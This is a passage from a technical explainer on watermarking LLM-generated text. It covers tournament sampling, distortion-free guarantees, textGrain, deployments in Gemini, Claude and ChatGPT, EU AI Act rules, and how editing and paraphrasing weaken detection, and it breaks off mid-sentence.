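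Dathathri and colleagues therefore offer several detectors. The simplest averages all the scores. Its p-value is easy to compute, since the number of 1s in an unmarked token's scores follows a binomial distribution. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this detector with 31 layers, an odd number, so that no token can have equally many 0s and 1s. A second detector gives early layers more weight, but it is unclear how much this helps. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that it performs much like the plain average, especially at high temperatures.

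The third detector is Bayesian. It learns from examples of marked and unmarked text to estimate the probability that a new text is marked. According to *MirrorMark* (2026), the detector's model of marked text takes into account whether the two sides of a match had different scores, since only such matches favor a 1. Dathathri and colleagues use this detector for most of their results. They set its threshold from the scores of unmarked answers, so its false positive rate depends on how well those answers represent the texts it is later used on. The detector can also leave uncertain texts unclassified, which lowers the error rate on the rest.

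Google's and Meta's researchers disagree about which rule gives the stronger mark. In tests on Gemma 7B at a temperature of 0.7, Dathathri and colleagues detected more texts with the tournament than with Aaronson's rule at equal length. The lead was largest when the model had little choice of words and nearly vanished when it had a lot. On the newer Qwen3.5-27B, Sander and colleagues found their two-key version of Aaronson's rule easier to detect than SynthID-Text at every level of variety in the answers. Each team tested its own scheme, and they used different models and detectors. The Bayesian detector may explain part of Google's lead, so neither result establishes which rule would give the stronger mark on a new model.

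### Two candidates per match, or more

When each match has two candidates, the tournament leaves every token's probability unchanged on average over random seeds. In the formula for one layer, $g_\ell(v)$ and $q_\ell$ both average one half, so the factor multiplying the old probability averages 1. Dathathri and colleagues call this setting non-distortionary.

A distortionary setting uses three or more candidates per match. A token with a score of 1 is then more likely to be among them, which strengthens the watermark but shifts the probabilities. Suppose one word has a probability of 90 percent and another has 10 percent, and the match has one layer. If their scores are equal, the probabilities don't change. If only the likely word has a score of 1, the unlikely word wins only when every draw produces it. If only the unlikely word has a score of 1, it wins unless every draw produces the likely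 word.

| Candidates per match | Likely word has the 1 | Unlikely word has the 1 | Average over all four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% | 88.2% |

The numbers are the likely word's chance of winning. With three candidates, that chance rises by 9.9 points in one case and falls by 17.1 in the other. The imbalance is similar to the green list's but weaker than it was there, where a δ of 2 cut the average to 83 percent. Dathathri and colleagues found that when both methods damaged perplexity equally, their distortionary setting was substantially easier to detect than a green list.

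### What "distortion-free" means

Papers use "distortion-free", "unbiased" and "non-distortionary" for several different guarantees. Dathathri and colleagues separate them by how much text they cover.

The weakest covers one token. If $r$ is the seed and $p(x)$ is the model's probability for token $x$, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\Pr(\text{the program picks }x\mid r)\bigr]=p(x).$$

Aaronson's rule and the two-candidate tournament both satisfy this condition. But the condition still allows texts that the model would rarely produce without a watermark. Suppose a user asks for ten coin flips, each on its own line after the same four-token phrase, and the model assigns heads and tails a probability of 50 percent each on every line. The context window is the same each time, so Aaronson's rule produces either ten heads or ten tails. Each flip is fair when averaged over keys, but a fair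 coin has a 1 in 512 chance of giving ten identical results.

The next level covers one whole text. For every prompt $x$ and every possible answer $y$, the probability of the entire answer must be right on average over keys:

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\bigl[P_{\text{marked}}(y\mid x,k)\bigr]=P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x).$$

To do this, Dathathri and colleagues use a method from earlier work that they call repeated context masking. The program keeps a list of the context windows it has already used in the answer. When a window comes up again, the program makes an ordinary random draw instead of a keyed one. In the coin example, the key then decides only the first flip. The detector can also skip repeated windows without losing anything, because those positions carry no mark. Sander and colleagues leave masking out of their main tests, since windows of three or more tokens seldom repeat within an answer.

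The strongest level covers several texts together. For $K$ prompts and $K$ answers, the joint probability of all the answers must equal the product of the model's own probabilities. A program can achieve this by storing the windows from the last $K$ answers, but the list grows with $K$, and the program leaves more of the common phrases unmarked. Dathathri and colleagues chose the guarantee for a single text, and Google tested that version on live Gemini traffic.

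This choice leaves the answers to different requests correlated. If a thousand users each ask for one coin flip in the same words, each user's first answer uses the same window and seed, so the results can be mostly heads or mostly tails. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that existing ways of deriving seeds inevitably reuse them once a model has answered enough requests.

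All three levels also average over keys, while a real operator uses one key for a long time. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) points out that this average hides a distortion, because for any fixed set of keyed numbers, a rule like Aaronson's gives one token all the probability instead of following the model's probabilities. Ordinary prose still reads well because each new window gets fresh numbers, so the preferences vary from sentence to sentence and roughly cancel. But the preference after any particular window stays the same as long as the key does, so a student model can still learn the watermark.

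This explains why researchers seem to disagree about Aaronson's scheme. Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that it does not degrade quality, because it changes only how the program uses the probabilities. The team behind the next scheme objected, in a 2023 summary for the research center Stanford CRFM, that it systematically biases outputs, visibly so for some prompts. Aaronson's claim holds for a single draw from a new window, but the bias appears in texts and prompts where windows recur.

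### A long list of random numbers instead of a context window

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues avoid the problem in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) by making the keyed numbers independent of the text. The provider generates one long secret sequence, which has a set of random numbers at each of its $n$ positions. For each answer, the program starts at a random place in the sequence and moves forward one position per token. It can pick tokens with Aaronson's rule, or it can lay them out in a secret order along a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick the one on which a single random number falls.

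A repeated phrase is now paired with different numbers each time, so the coin flips are properly random. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that their version of Aaronson's rule is distortion-free when the numbers are random. This holds for the whole text if the answer has at most $n$ tokens, because no position in the sequence is used twice. The guarantee covers only one text at a time, because the starting place determines the whole answer to a given prompt, so there are at most $n$ different answers.

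Detection is harder, because the detector doesn't know where in the sequence the text began, or whether someone has since inserted or deleted words. It has to try many alignments and keep the best one. Since the best of many alignments looks good even for unmarked text, the detector repeats the search with freshly generated random sequences and counts how often one of them fits at least as well. If this happens $c$ times in $N$ trials, the p-value is

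$$p=\frac{c+1}{N+1}.$$

With 99 trials, the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 100, and reaching 1 in 100,000 takes at least 99,999 trials. Feng and colleagues found that Bileve, a later scheme whose detector also aligns the text with a key sequence, took 144 seconds to check one text with its default of 20 trials. SynthID-Text's plain average and Aaronson's score need only one pass over the text and a standard formula.

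### Marks that nobody can detect without the key

A user can detect Aaronson's basic scheme by asking the same question twice. Against SynthID-Text, the user could collect many short answers to one prompt and look for unusual frequencies. Christ, Gunn and Zamir, in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, aim to rule out every such test. They require that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even if it can send as many prompts as it has time for and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers.

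The requirement rests on a standard cryptographic tool, the pseudorandom function. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define this as a keyed function that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one, except with an advantage of at most $2^{-\lambda}$, where λ is the security parameter. When λ is 128, the advantage is smaller than one in $10^{38}$. Undetectability is weaker than distortion-freeness in one respect, because someone with unlimited computing power could find the mark. But it holds across any practical number of answers, and the provider doesn't have to remember earlier windows.

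Christ and colleagues first turn every token into a string of bits, so that the model always chooses between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the probability of a 1 and $u$ is a keyed number between 0 and 1, the program writes 1 when $u\le p$ and 0 otherwise. The detector adds $\ln(1/u)$ for each 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ for each 0. In unmarked text this averages 1 per bit. In marked text the average is

$$1-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

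which is 1 plus the entropy of the bit, measured with natural logarithms. For a fair choice it is 1.69, more than the 1.5 of Aaronson's score.

However, scoring each bit adds noise that outweighs this gain. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token in a simple code. If the model makes only one fair choice per token, each token adds 0.69 of evidence but also the noise of 17 scores. Two hundred tokens would then score only about 2.4 standard deviations above chance, compared with 7 under Aaronson's rule.

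The numbers $u$ must also never repeat in a way that a user could notice, so the program can't derive them from a short context window. It begins each answer with ordinary random draws and tracks how improbable the text so far is. Once this opening is so improbable that it will practically never occur again, the program uses it as the seed for everything that follows. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible endpoint. Answers with too little entropy, including most short replies, never produce such an opening and stay unmarked.

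Changing a single bit of the opening also destroys the seed for the rest of the text. The MIT notes then describe pseudorandom codes, a later construction that lets a mark survive when someone flips a constant fraction of the bits.

### Unbiased schemes from 2025 and 2026

*QuantileMark* (2026) sorts distortion-free schemes by what the key controls. In some, such as Aaronson's scheme and the Stanford scheme, the key supplies the random numbers used to draw the next word. In others, the key raises or lowers the words' probabilities, and the next word is then drawn at random as usual. These changes cancel out when averaged over random keys. *QuantileMark* lists SynthID-Text in the first group, but the formula for one tournament layer shows that it also fits the second.

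BiMark (2025) is a simple example of canceling shifts. As *WeaveMark* (2026) describes it, the program splits the vocabulary in two, and a keyed coin flip decides which part to favor. A token whose probability rises by a certain percentage on heads falls by the same percentage on tails. The program repeats this in several layers with new splits. A likely word therefore cannot lose more probability than it gains, as it can with the green-list boost.

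In a layered scheme, a strong first layer concentrates the probability on a few tokens, which leaves little randomness for later layers to use. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) argues that weaker individual layers therefore produce a better mark overall. *TTMark* (2026) tries to make more randomness available by embedding the mark in pairs of tokens instead of single ones.

OpenAI's textGrain, also from 2026, limits how much of the model's randomness the key may replace. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe the method in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The key divides the vocabulary into blocks and gives each block a set of random scores, arranged in columns. At each position, the program uses one column and shifts probability toward blocks with high scores there. Each block's probability, averaged over the columns, must equal its original probability, and the key may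 determine at most a fixed share β of the entropy. Tokens within a block keep their relative probabilities. The rest of the choice is still random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The detector adds up logarithms much as Aaronson's does.

Detecting textGrain takes more text than detecting Aaronson's scheme when the next token is nearly certain. Let Δ be the probability that the next token is not the most likely one. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, with a fixed number of columns and a fixed β, even the best possible detector for textGrain needs a length of text that grows like $1/\Delta^2$ as Δ shrinks. For Aaronson's scheme, the best detector needs only about $1/\Delta$. Apart from logarithmic factors, a tenfold drop in Δ therefore requires a hundred times as much text with textGrain and ten times as much with Aaronson's scheme.

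Aaronson's own score does not achieve the better rate, though, because simple sums follow the $1/\Delta^2$ law for his scheme too. An operator needs a more elaborate detector to get the advantage. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that a scheme can keep some genuine randomness without the loss. Their small example mixes Aaronson's rule with ordinary draws, gives up as much entropy as textGrain, and remains detectable where textGrain does not. They attribute the difference to the limited number of columns. With more columns and a sufficient entropy budget, textGrain also becomes easier to detect.

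## The watermarks used in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

As of December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text from their chatbots. Google and Anthropic use versions of the tournament scheme, SynthID-Text, and OpenAI uses textGrain. Each company has its own key and decides which users get marked text and who may run the detector.

### Gemini and the test on nearly 20 million responses

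Google went first, building SynthID-Text into the Gemini app and website, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It released the code in October 2024, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Developers can add the watermark to their own models through Transformers, a widely used software library, and Google's documentation lists a production-grade version for that library. Developers choose their own keys, so having the code does not let them detect Gemini's watermark.

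Dathathri and colleagues report a test on Gemini's real users. Google sent some requests to a model with the watermark and others to the same model without it, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on nearly 20 million responses. The differences were not statistically significant. With so many responses, a general drop in user satisfaction would probably have shown up. But ratings only measure satisfaction, and users are more likely to mark down awkward prose than a factual error they didn't notice.

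### What EU law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, mainly because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognize it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Act and the European Commission's help desk, lists two exemptions: systems that only help with editing and do not substantially change the user's input, and systems that the law authorizes for detecting or preventing crime. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

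The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems, while those already on the market had a grace period that ended on December 2. The EU is still working on common technical standards for the marks and on rules for making detection work across providers, according to 凤凰网科技. In some situations, companies therefore have to comply without knowing exactly what will count as compliance.

The Commission also published a code of practice in June 2026, which companies can sign to show how they will meet the duty. According to 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's watermark, the code makes an imperceptible watermark a basic requirement. An image file can carry a signed note about its origin, but plain text loses that note when someone copies and pastes it, so the words themselves are almost the only place to put a mark.

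### Claude

Anthropic has signed the code, both for its models and for the products built on them. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company commits to marking all text from Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026. This includes text from the API (the interface other companies' software uses to access the model) and from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The EU rule prompted the change, but the marks apply wherever Anthropic offers Claude, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*. In August, Anthropic was still working on marking text from older models.

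Anthropic's method is based on Google's published scheme. Simons (2026) explains in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that it adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user. It is weak in short or factual answers, proofread text and code because they have little entropy, as described earlier. Anthropic's commitment covers Claude Code's output, but much of that output has little room for a mark.

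Southern (2026) points out in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that the marks can also appear on human writing that Claude has edited. The Act's exemption for editing aids would not require a mark on a lightly corrected essay, but Anthropic marks everything its supported models generate. A detector will have almost nothing to find if Claude changes a few commas, but it may well flag a student's essay that Claude has rewritten throughout, even if the ideas and research are entirely the student's.

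### ChatGPT and textGrain

OpenAI announced its watermark on October 5, 2026, four years after Aaronson worked on one there. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes the plan. Over the following weeks, OpenAI would start watermarking eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, for EU users on all plans. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text remains unmarked by default. API customers in any country could turn the watermark on for certain models, but it is off by default. OpenAI also said it would release the technology as open source and add details to its technical report.

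机器之心 gives a worked example from that report. After "The morning was", the model gives "warm" a probability of 30 percent, "cold" 25, "mild" 15, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 10 each. The key sorts the words into three blocks and selects a column of new probabilities for them.

| Block | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| warm, calm | 40% | 4% |
| cold, sunny | 35% | 69% |
| mild, bright | 25% | 27% |

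Words in the same block keep their relative probabilities, so "cold" rises from 25 to 49 percent and "warm" falls from 30 to 3. The program then makes a random draw, which produces "cold" in the example. The entropy at this position drops from 2.43 bits to 1.96, a loss of about a fifth. OpenAI's entropy budget limits the average loss over all keys, so the loss at a single position can exceed the budget.

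In OpenAI's tests, with a target false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology (roughly 150 words each) and about 95 percent of 400-token ones. OpenAI describes the rates as "substantially lower" in mathematics, where a writer has fewer words to choose from. The company also found no practically meaningful loss on benchmarks when it turned on the watermark in its Astra model, according to 樊 (2026) in the *China Science Daily* newspaper article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*.

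Editing makes the watermark much harder to detect. 樊 gives OpenAI's results for texts of 400 tokens. The detector found 92 percent of the unedited texts, 66 percent after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17 percent after a quarter were replaced. If the scores are normally distributed, these rates correspond to averages of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4 standard deviations above chance. Replacing a quarter of the words thus cut the average score by more than 60 percent. The score fell by more than a quarter because each new word also disturbs the pattern at the tokens that follow it. These averages are rough, because the calculation treats all the texts as equally easy to watermark.

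Longer texts can make up for some of the loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that if only a share ε of the tokens still carries the watermark after editing, the best possible detector needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as much text, so halving the share quadruples the length needed. This holds for both textGrain and Aaronson's scheme. By this rule, the texts with a quarter of their words replaced would need to be about seven times as long, or nearly 3,000 tokens, to reach the original detection rate of 92 percent.

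### Comparing the schemes

In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared the schemes on one open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They had it write 200-token answers at a temperature of 1 and set each scheme to leave the same amount of variety in the answers. They used a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of OpenAI's.

Meta also tested watermarking with speculative decoding, which many operators use to save time. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the large model rejects a token, it draws a replacement. With the usual methods, the replacement either carries no mark or is marked with a different key. Replacements made up about a third of the text in these experiments. TextSeal2 derives replacements from leftover random numbers of the original key, so they carry the same mark.

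| Scheme | Answers detected, ordinary decoding | Answers detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain with OpenAI's own method for drafts | not applicable | 84% |
| TextSeal, Meta's earlier scheme | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary decoding, the differences between SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 could be due to chance, because the margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points for every scheme except TextSeal. With speculative decoding, the gaps are large. OpenAI's own method recovers most of the loss, but it makes the large model accept fewer of the drafts and produce about 5 percent fewer tokens per round.

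Meta chose these settings and built the versions of its competitors' schemes that it tested, so the speculative column does not show how well Google or OpenAI can detect their own products' text. Other developers' comparisons have the same weakness, and every company's tests put its own scheme first or tied for first. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat every other scheme OpenAI tested, including SynthID-Text. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French company Mistral on December 2, 2026, reports detecting 91 to 95 percent of 256-token answers at the false positive rate Meta used, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2.

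The detection rates reported for textGrain also differ. Meta detected 89 percent of 200-token texts, while OpenAI detected 80 percent at the same length despite allowing ten times as many false positives. The subjects of the texts and the strength of the watermark may explain part of the difference. Meta's higher rate is also likely due in part to Qwen3.5-9B being a small model run at a high temperature, which leaves more choice at each token than a stronger model normally has. OpenAI's figure is probably the better guide to detection in ordinary ChatGPT text.

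### What a detection says about authorship

A positive result is evidence that at least part of a passage came from a particular company's models, but it does not show how much. OpenAI warns that its mark cannot distinguish a person's contribution to a text from the model's, establish who owns the text or is legally responsible for it, identify the account behind it, or show whether its content is true. Xiang Li, the textGrain report's first author, told 樊 that marks in individual tokens cannot distinguish an essay the model wrote from one it merely polished, because the detector compares words with the key and does not measure which ideas matter.

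Editing also makes a positive result less trustworthy. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 100 of them marked, nearly half of the flags were wrong even though the detector found every marked essay. If each essay has 400 tokens and writers replace a quarter of the words in the marked ones with synonyms, OpenAI's detector finds only 17 of the 100, and about 85 percent of the flags are wrong.

A negative result is even weaker evidence. A person may have written the passage, but it may also be AI text that is too short for the detector or that someone has translated or reworded. It may also come from a ChatGPT user outside the EU, an API customer who left the watermark off, an older model, or a company whose key the detector doesn't have. Schools and editors who use these tools should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look further, as 樊 recommends, and should not treat the absence of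 one as proof that a person wrote the text.

Deciding who can use a detector is difficult. OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and expert organizations, and its tool reports only whether it finds the company's mark. Li argues that with an open detector, anyone could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared. But if the detector is closed, a student or journalist accused because of a flag cannot rerun the test. The EU's code requires signatories to help users and other third parties detect their marks. Anthropic promised to do so, but it had not yet published its detection tools when it announced the marks in August.

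TextSeal2 offers a possible compromise. It combines two keys into a single watermark, and the operator can publish one of them. Anyone can then run a weaker test with the public key, while the operator keeps the other for the full test. If someone uses the public test to edit out the public key's signal, enough of the private key's signal may remain for the operator to detect.

### Marked text on the web

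As companies replace their older models, watermarked text should make up a growing share of new web text, and therefore of future training data. Coverage will remain uneven as long as ChatGPT's watermark is limited to the EU by default while Claude's applies worldwide.

The marks will also come from separate keys. 樊 reports that the companies' schemes are incompatible and that each detector works only on its own company's text. Even a single company may use many keys. Mistral's scheme picks a hidden set of keys for each request, and its experiments use up to 64 sets of eight. A developer who wants to keep machine-written text out of a training set would therefore need help from every provider. Although Anthropic uses Google's method, a detector that has only Gemini's key can't detect Claude's mark.

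## What editing and paraphrasing do to a watermark

Text often changes before anyone tests it for a watermark. People correct sentences, cut paragraphs, paste passages into longer documents or ask another model to reword them. After these changes, some tokens still fit the watermark's key, but the rest fit it only by chance, so the detector's score falls.

### How random edits dilute the score

Suppose that someone changes a share $e$ of the tokens at random places, and that the pattern at each token depends on the $h$ tokens before it. A position keeps its signal only if the token and its whole context window survive. Each of these $h+1$ tokens survives with probability $1-e$, so the share of positions that still carry the signal is

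$$s=(1-e)^{h+1}.$$

Everywhere else, the token matches the key only as often as it would by chance. The excess over chance shrinks to $s$ times its original size, while the noise stays about the same, so a score of $z$ falls to about $sz$. The table shows this for a text that originally scored 8.

| Tokens changed | Fixed list ($h=0$) | $h=1$ | $h=2$ | $h=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
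| 10% | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

When a quarter of the tokens change, 56 percent of the positions keep their signal with a window of one token, but only 24 percent do with a window of four. Text with the one-token window still passes the usual threshold of 4, while text with the four-token window looks much like ordinary text. In OpenAI's results, textGrain's score fell by more than 60 percent after such edits, which is close to what the formula gives for a window of two or three tokens.

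Longer texts make up for part of the loss. The excess grows linearly with the number of tokens $T$ and the noise only with $\sqrt{T}$, so the score grows with the square root of the length. With a window of four, the edited text would have to be about 4.4 times as long to reach a score of 4, and 18 times as long to get back to 8. The extra length helps someone who can pool many posts from one account, but it isn't available to a teacher with a single short essay.

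Even light editing can make a faint watermark much harder to detect. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tested Aaronson's scheme on 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B. They used a temperature of 0.3, which leaves the model little choice of words and so makes the watermark faint. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found 87.8 percent of the unedited texts. After random synonyms replaced 5 percent of the tokens, it found 64.7 percent. It found only 30.2 percent when the replacements targeted the 5 percent of tokens with the strongest signal, but an editor could not identify those tokens without the key.

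The downside of robustness is that a text can still test as a company's own after someone changes a crucial fact in it, and people can also forge marks. Feng and colleagues therefore put two marks into every token. The first mark's window is a single token, and the second's is the entire preceding text. An edit destroys the second mark from that point onward but damages the first for only a token or two. If the detector finds the first mark without the second, someone has probably altered the text. In their tests, this method's detection rate for altered texts was over 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single-mark scheme. An edit in the last sentence should be much harder to catch, since it leaves most of the second mark intact.

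### How a real rewrite differs from random edits

The formula applies to changes spread evenly through a text, but people often rewrite one passage and leave the next alone. If someone replaces a single block of 50 tokens in a 200-token text with a window of four, the pattern breaks at those 50 positions and the next four. The other 146 positions, or 73 percent, keep their signal, compared with 24 percent when the same number of changes is scattered.

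Full paraphrases also leave some stretches of the original text unchanged. Names, technical terms and set phrases tend to survive, and a long word may consist of several tokens, so it can preserve part of the watermark's pattern. But a paraphrase can also reorder the material, merge sentences and shorten the text, and the evidence in any deleted token is lost.

A scheme can do well against random edits and badly against paraphrasing. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) gives an example from diffusion language models, which need not write their tokens from left to right. After a fifth of the tokens were randomly deleted, inserted or substituted, the paper's scheme still had an AUC above 96 percent. The AUC is the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is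 perfect. When another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrased the texts instead, detectors for the three schemes tested found only 2.2 to 8.5 percent of them at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

### The paraphrase experiments of 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER to test how much of a watermark survives paraphrasing (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. Translators choose different words and divide sentences differently, so the model learned to vary both. One setting controls how many words it changes, and another controls how much it reorders the text.

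Two older models, GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, generated 300-token texts with a green-list watermark, and DIPPER rewrote each text once. The table shows the share of texts that the detector still flagged at a false positive rate of 1 percent. At a word-change setting of 20, roughly 20 percent of the words differ.

| Word-change setting | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 100% | 99.9% |
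| 20 | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 40 | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| 60 | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| 60, with reordering | 57.2% | 52.8% |

Even at the strongest setting, about 94 percent of the rewrites passed an automatic test for preserved meaning. Krishna and colleagues proposed that providers store every answer and search the collection for texts with a similar meaning. In a database of 15 million answers, this search found 80 to 97 percent of the paraphrases at the same false positive rate. But storing every answer is a serious privacy problem.

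Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had a model paraphrase passages of about 300 tokens several times in a row. Detection of the watermark fell from 99.3 percent to 9.7 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The paraphrasing also degraded the text somewhat. Human raters gave 89 percent of paraphrases from the DIPPER model one of the top two grades for language, but only 70 percent received one of those grades for preserving the content.

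*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), by the inventors of the green list, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The study watermarked texts from LLaMA-7B with a window of one token, γ at 0.25 and δ at 2. DIPPER and GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, then rewrote them. For 200-token texts, the AUC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.85 and 0.95. For texts that were originally 600 tokens long, it stayed above 0.9, even though GPT-3.5 cut them to about 300.

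These results conflict less than they seem to. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to finding only about 30 percent of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The AUC includes performance at every threshold, even those that would falsely accuse far too many people, so Krishna and colleagues recommend using a fixed, low false positive rate.

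Kirchenbauer and colleagues also recruited 14 graduate students to paraphrase watermarked answers by hand. The students knew they were meant to remove the watermark while keeping the length and meaning, and the best three won $100 gift certificates. They weakened the watermark more than either machine did, but about 800 tokens were still enough on average to detect it at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

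A short formula shows how little of the pattern has to remain. If the green share of a text is $\gamma(1+\varepsilon)$ instead of $\gamma$, the expected score reaches $z$ after

$$T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

tokens. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a score of about 4.26. With 800 tokens and γ at 0.25, this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.26, so roughly 32 percent of the tokens in the students' texts were green, against 25 percent by chance. Such a small excess is invisible in a paragraph but clear over several pages. It can only add up if the later pages carry it too, and a text that someone keeps rewriting may lose it altogether.

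### Detectors for partly marked text

Mixing marked text with unmarked text can hide a watermark even if nobody edits the marked words. Suppose a marked passage of 150 tokens scores 8 on its own, and someone adds 450 unmarked tokens around it. The excess of green tokens stays the same, but the noise doubles because the text is four times as long, so the score drops to 4. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, such mixing hurt detection more than machine paraphrasing did when only a quarter of the text was marked.

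Their remedy, WinMax, scores every continuous stretch of the document and keeps the highest result. For the document above, it would recover the score of 8. But searching many stretches turns up more high scores by chance, so the detector needs a higher threshold. WinMax clearly beat the ordinary count when only a tenth of the text was marked.

Edits scattered through a text leave no long unedited stretch for a detector to find. Li, Ruan and colleagues instead assume that each token still carries the signal with some probability and is otherwise noise. For Aaronson's scheme, each token's p-value is one minus its keyed number. These p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text, while marked text has more small ones. Their detector, Tr-GoF, looks for the point where the actual spread differs most from the even one. It ignores the most extreme values because they would make the result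 unstable.

This method helps when the model had little choice and editors have changed a lot. When the next token is nearly certain, a detector that simply sums Aaronson's scores needs far more text than the best possible detector, as the comparison with textGrain showed. Li and colleagues prove that Tr-GoF achieves the better rate without information about how many tokens still carry the mark or how much choice the model had. If the most likely token has a probability of 95 percent at every position, the simple sum needs about 20 times as much text.

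### Marks in the meaning of sentences

The main response to paraphrasing is to stop marking individual words. A paraphrase changes the wording of a sentence but should keep its meaning, so a pattern in the meanings has a better chance of surviving. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, adapt the green list to whole sentences:

1. An encoder, a separate model, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which represents a point in a space of meanings. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together.
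2. Three random planes cut this space into eight regions.
3. The region of the previous sentence seeds a random choice of two regions in which the next sentence may lie.
4. The language model writes a complete candidate sentence. If the candidate lies in an allowed region and not too close to a plane, the program keeps it. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The detector counts the sentences that lie in allowed regions and computes $z$ as before, with sentences in place of tokens. If all eight regions are equally common, the model has to generate about four candidates for every sentence it keeps. The ban on sentences near a plane raises that number.

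At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector caught 33.9 percent of the news texts watermarked with SemStamp and 17.4 percent of those watermarked with a green list after GPT-3.5 had paraphrased them. For paraphrased texts about books, it caught 55.0 percent with SemStamp and 17.2 percent with the green list. SemStamp did slightly worse on unedited news, where the detector caught 93.9 percent of its texts, compared with 98.4 percent for the green list.

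One weakness is that a short text has few sentences to test, so a paraphrase that moves only some of them out of the allowed regions can prevent detection. Chance would put a quarter of the sentences in those regions. If all ten sentences of a text lie there, the score is 5.5. If a paraphrase leaves only six there, the score drops to 2.6 and the exact p-value is about 2 percent, above a 1 percent threshold. Random planes can also separate two sentences with nearly the same meaning. *k-SemStamp* (2024) reduces this problem by grouping typical sentences from a subject area into clusters and using the clusters as regions.

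Another weakness is that each sentence's allowed regions depend on the sentence before it. If a paraphraser splits a sentence in two, the next sentence has a new predecessor, which may allow different regions. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 web texts and found that most came back with a different number of sentences. Their scheme removes the dependence by dividing a secret sequence of bits into blocks of eight and assigning a block to each sentence by its place in the text. Each sentence also has eight bits of its own, one for each of eight secret directions in the space of meanings. A bit is 1 if the sentence points to one side and 0 if it points to the other. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the program picks one whose bits match as much of the assigned block as possible. If the bits behave like independent coin flips, the best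 candidate matches all eight bits about 22 percent of the time and at least seven about 90 percent of the time.

The detector has to work out which sentence belongs to which block. It tries the text as it stands, then with each pair of neighboring sentences merged, then with each sentence split in the middle. For every version, it finds the cheapest way to line up the text's blocks $b_i$ with the secret blocks $s_j$:

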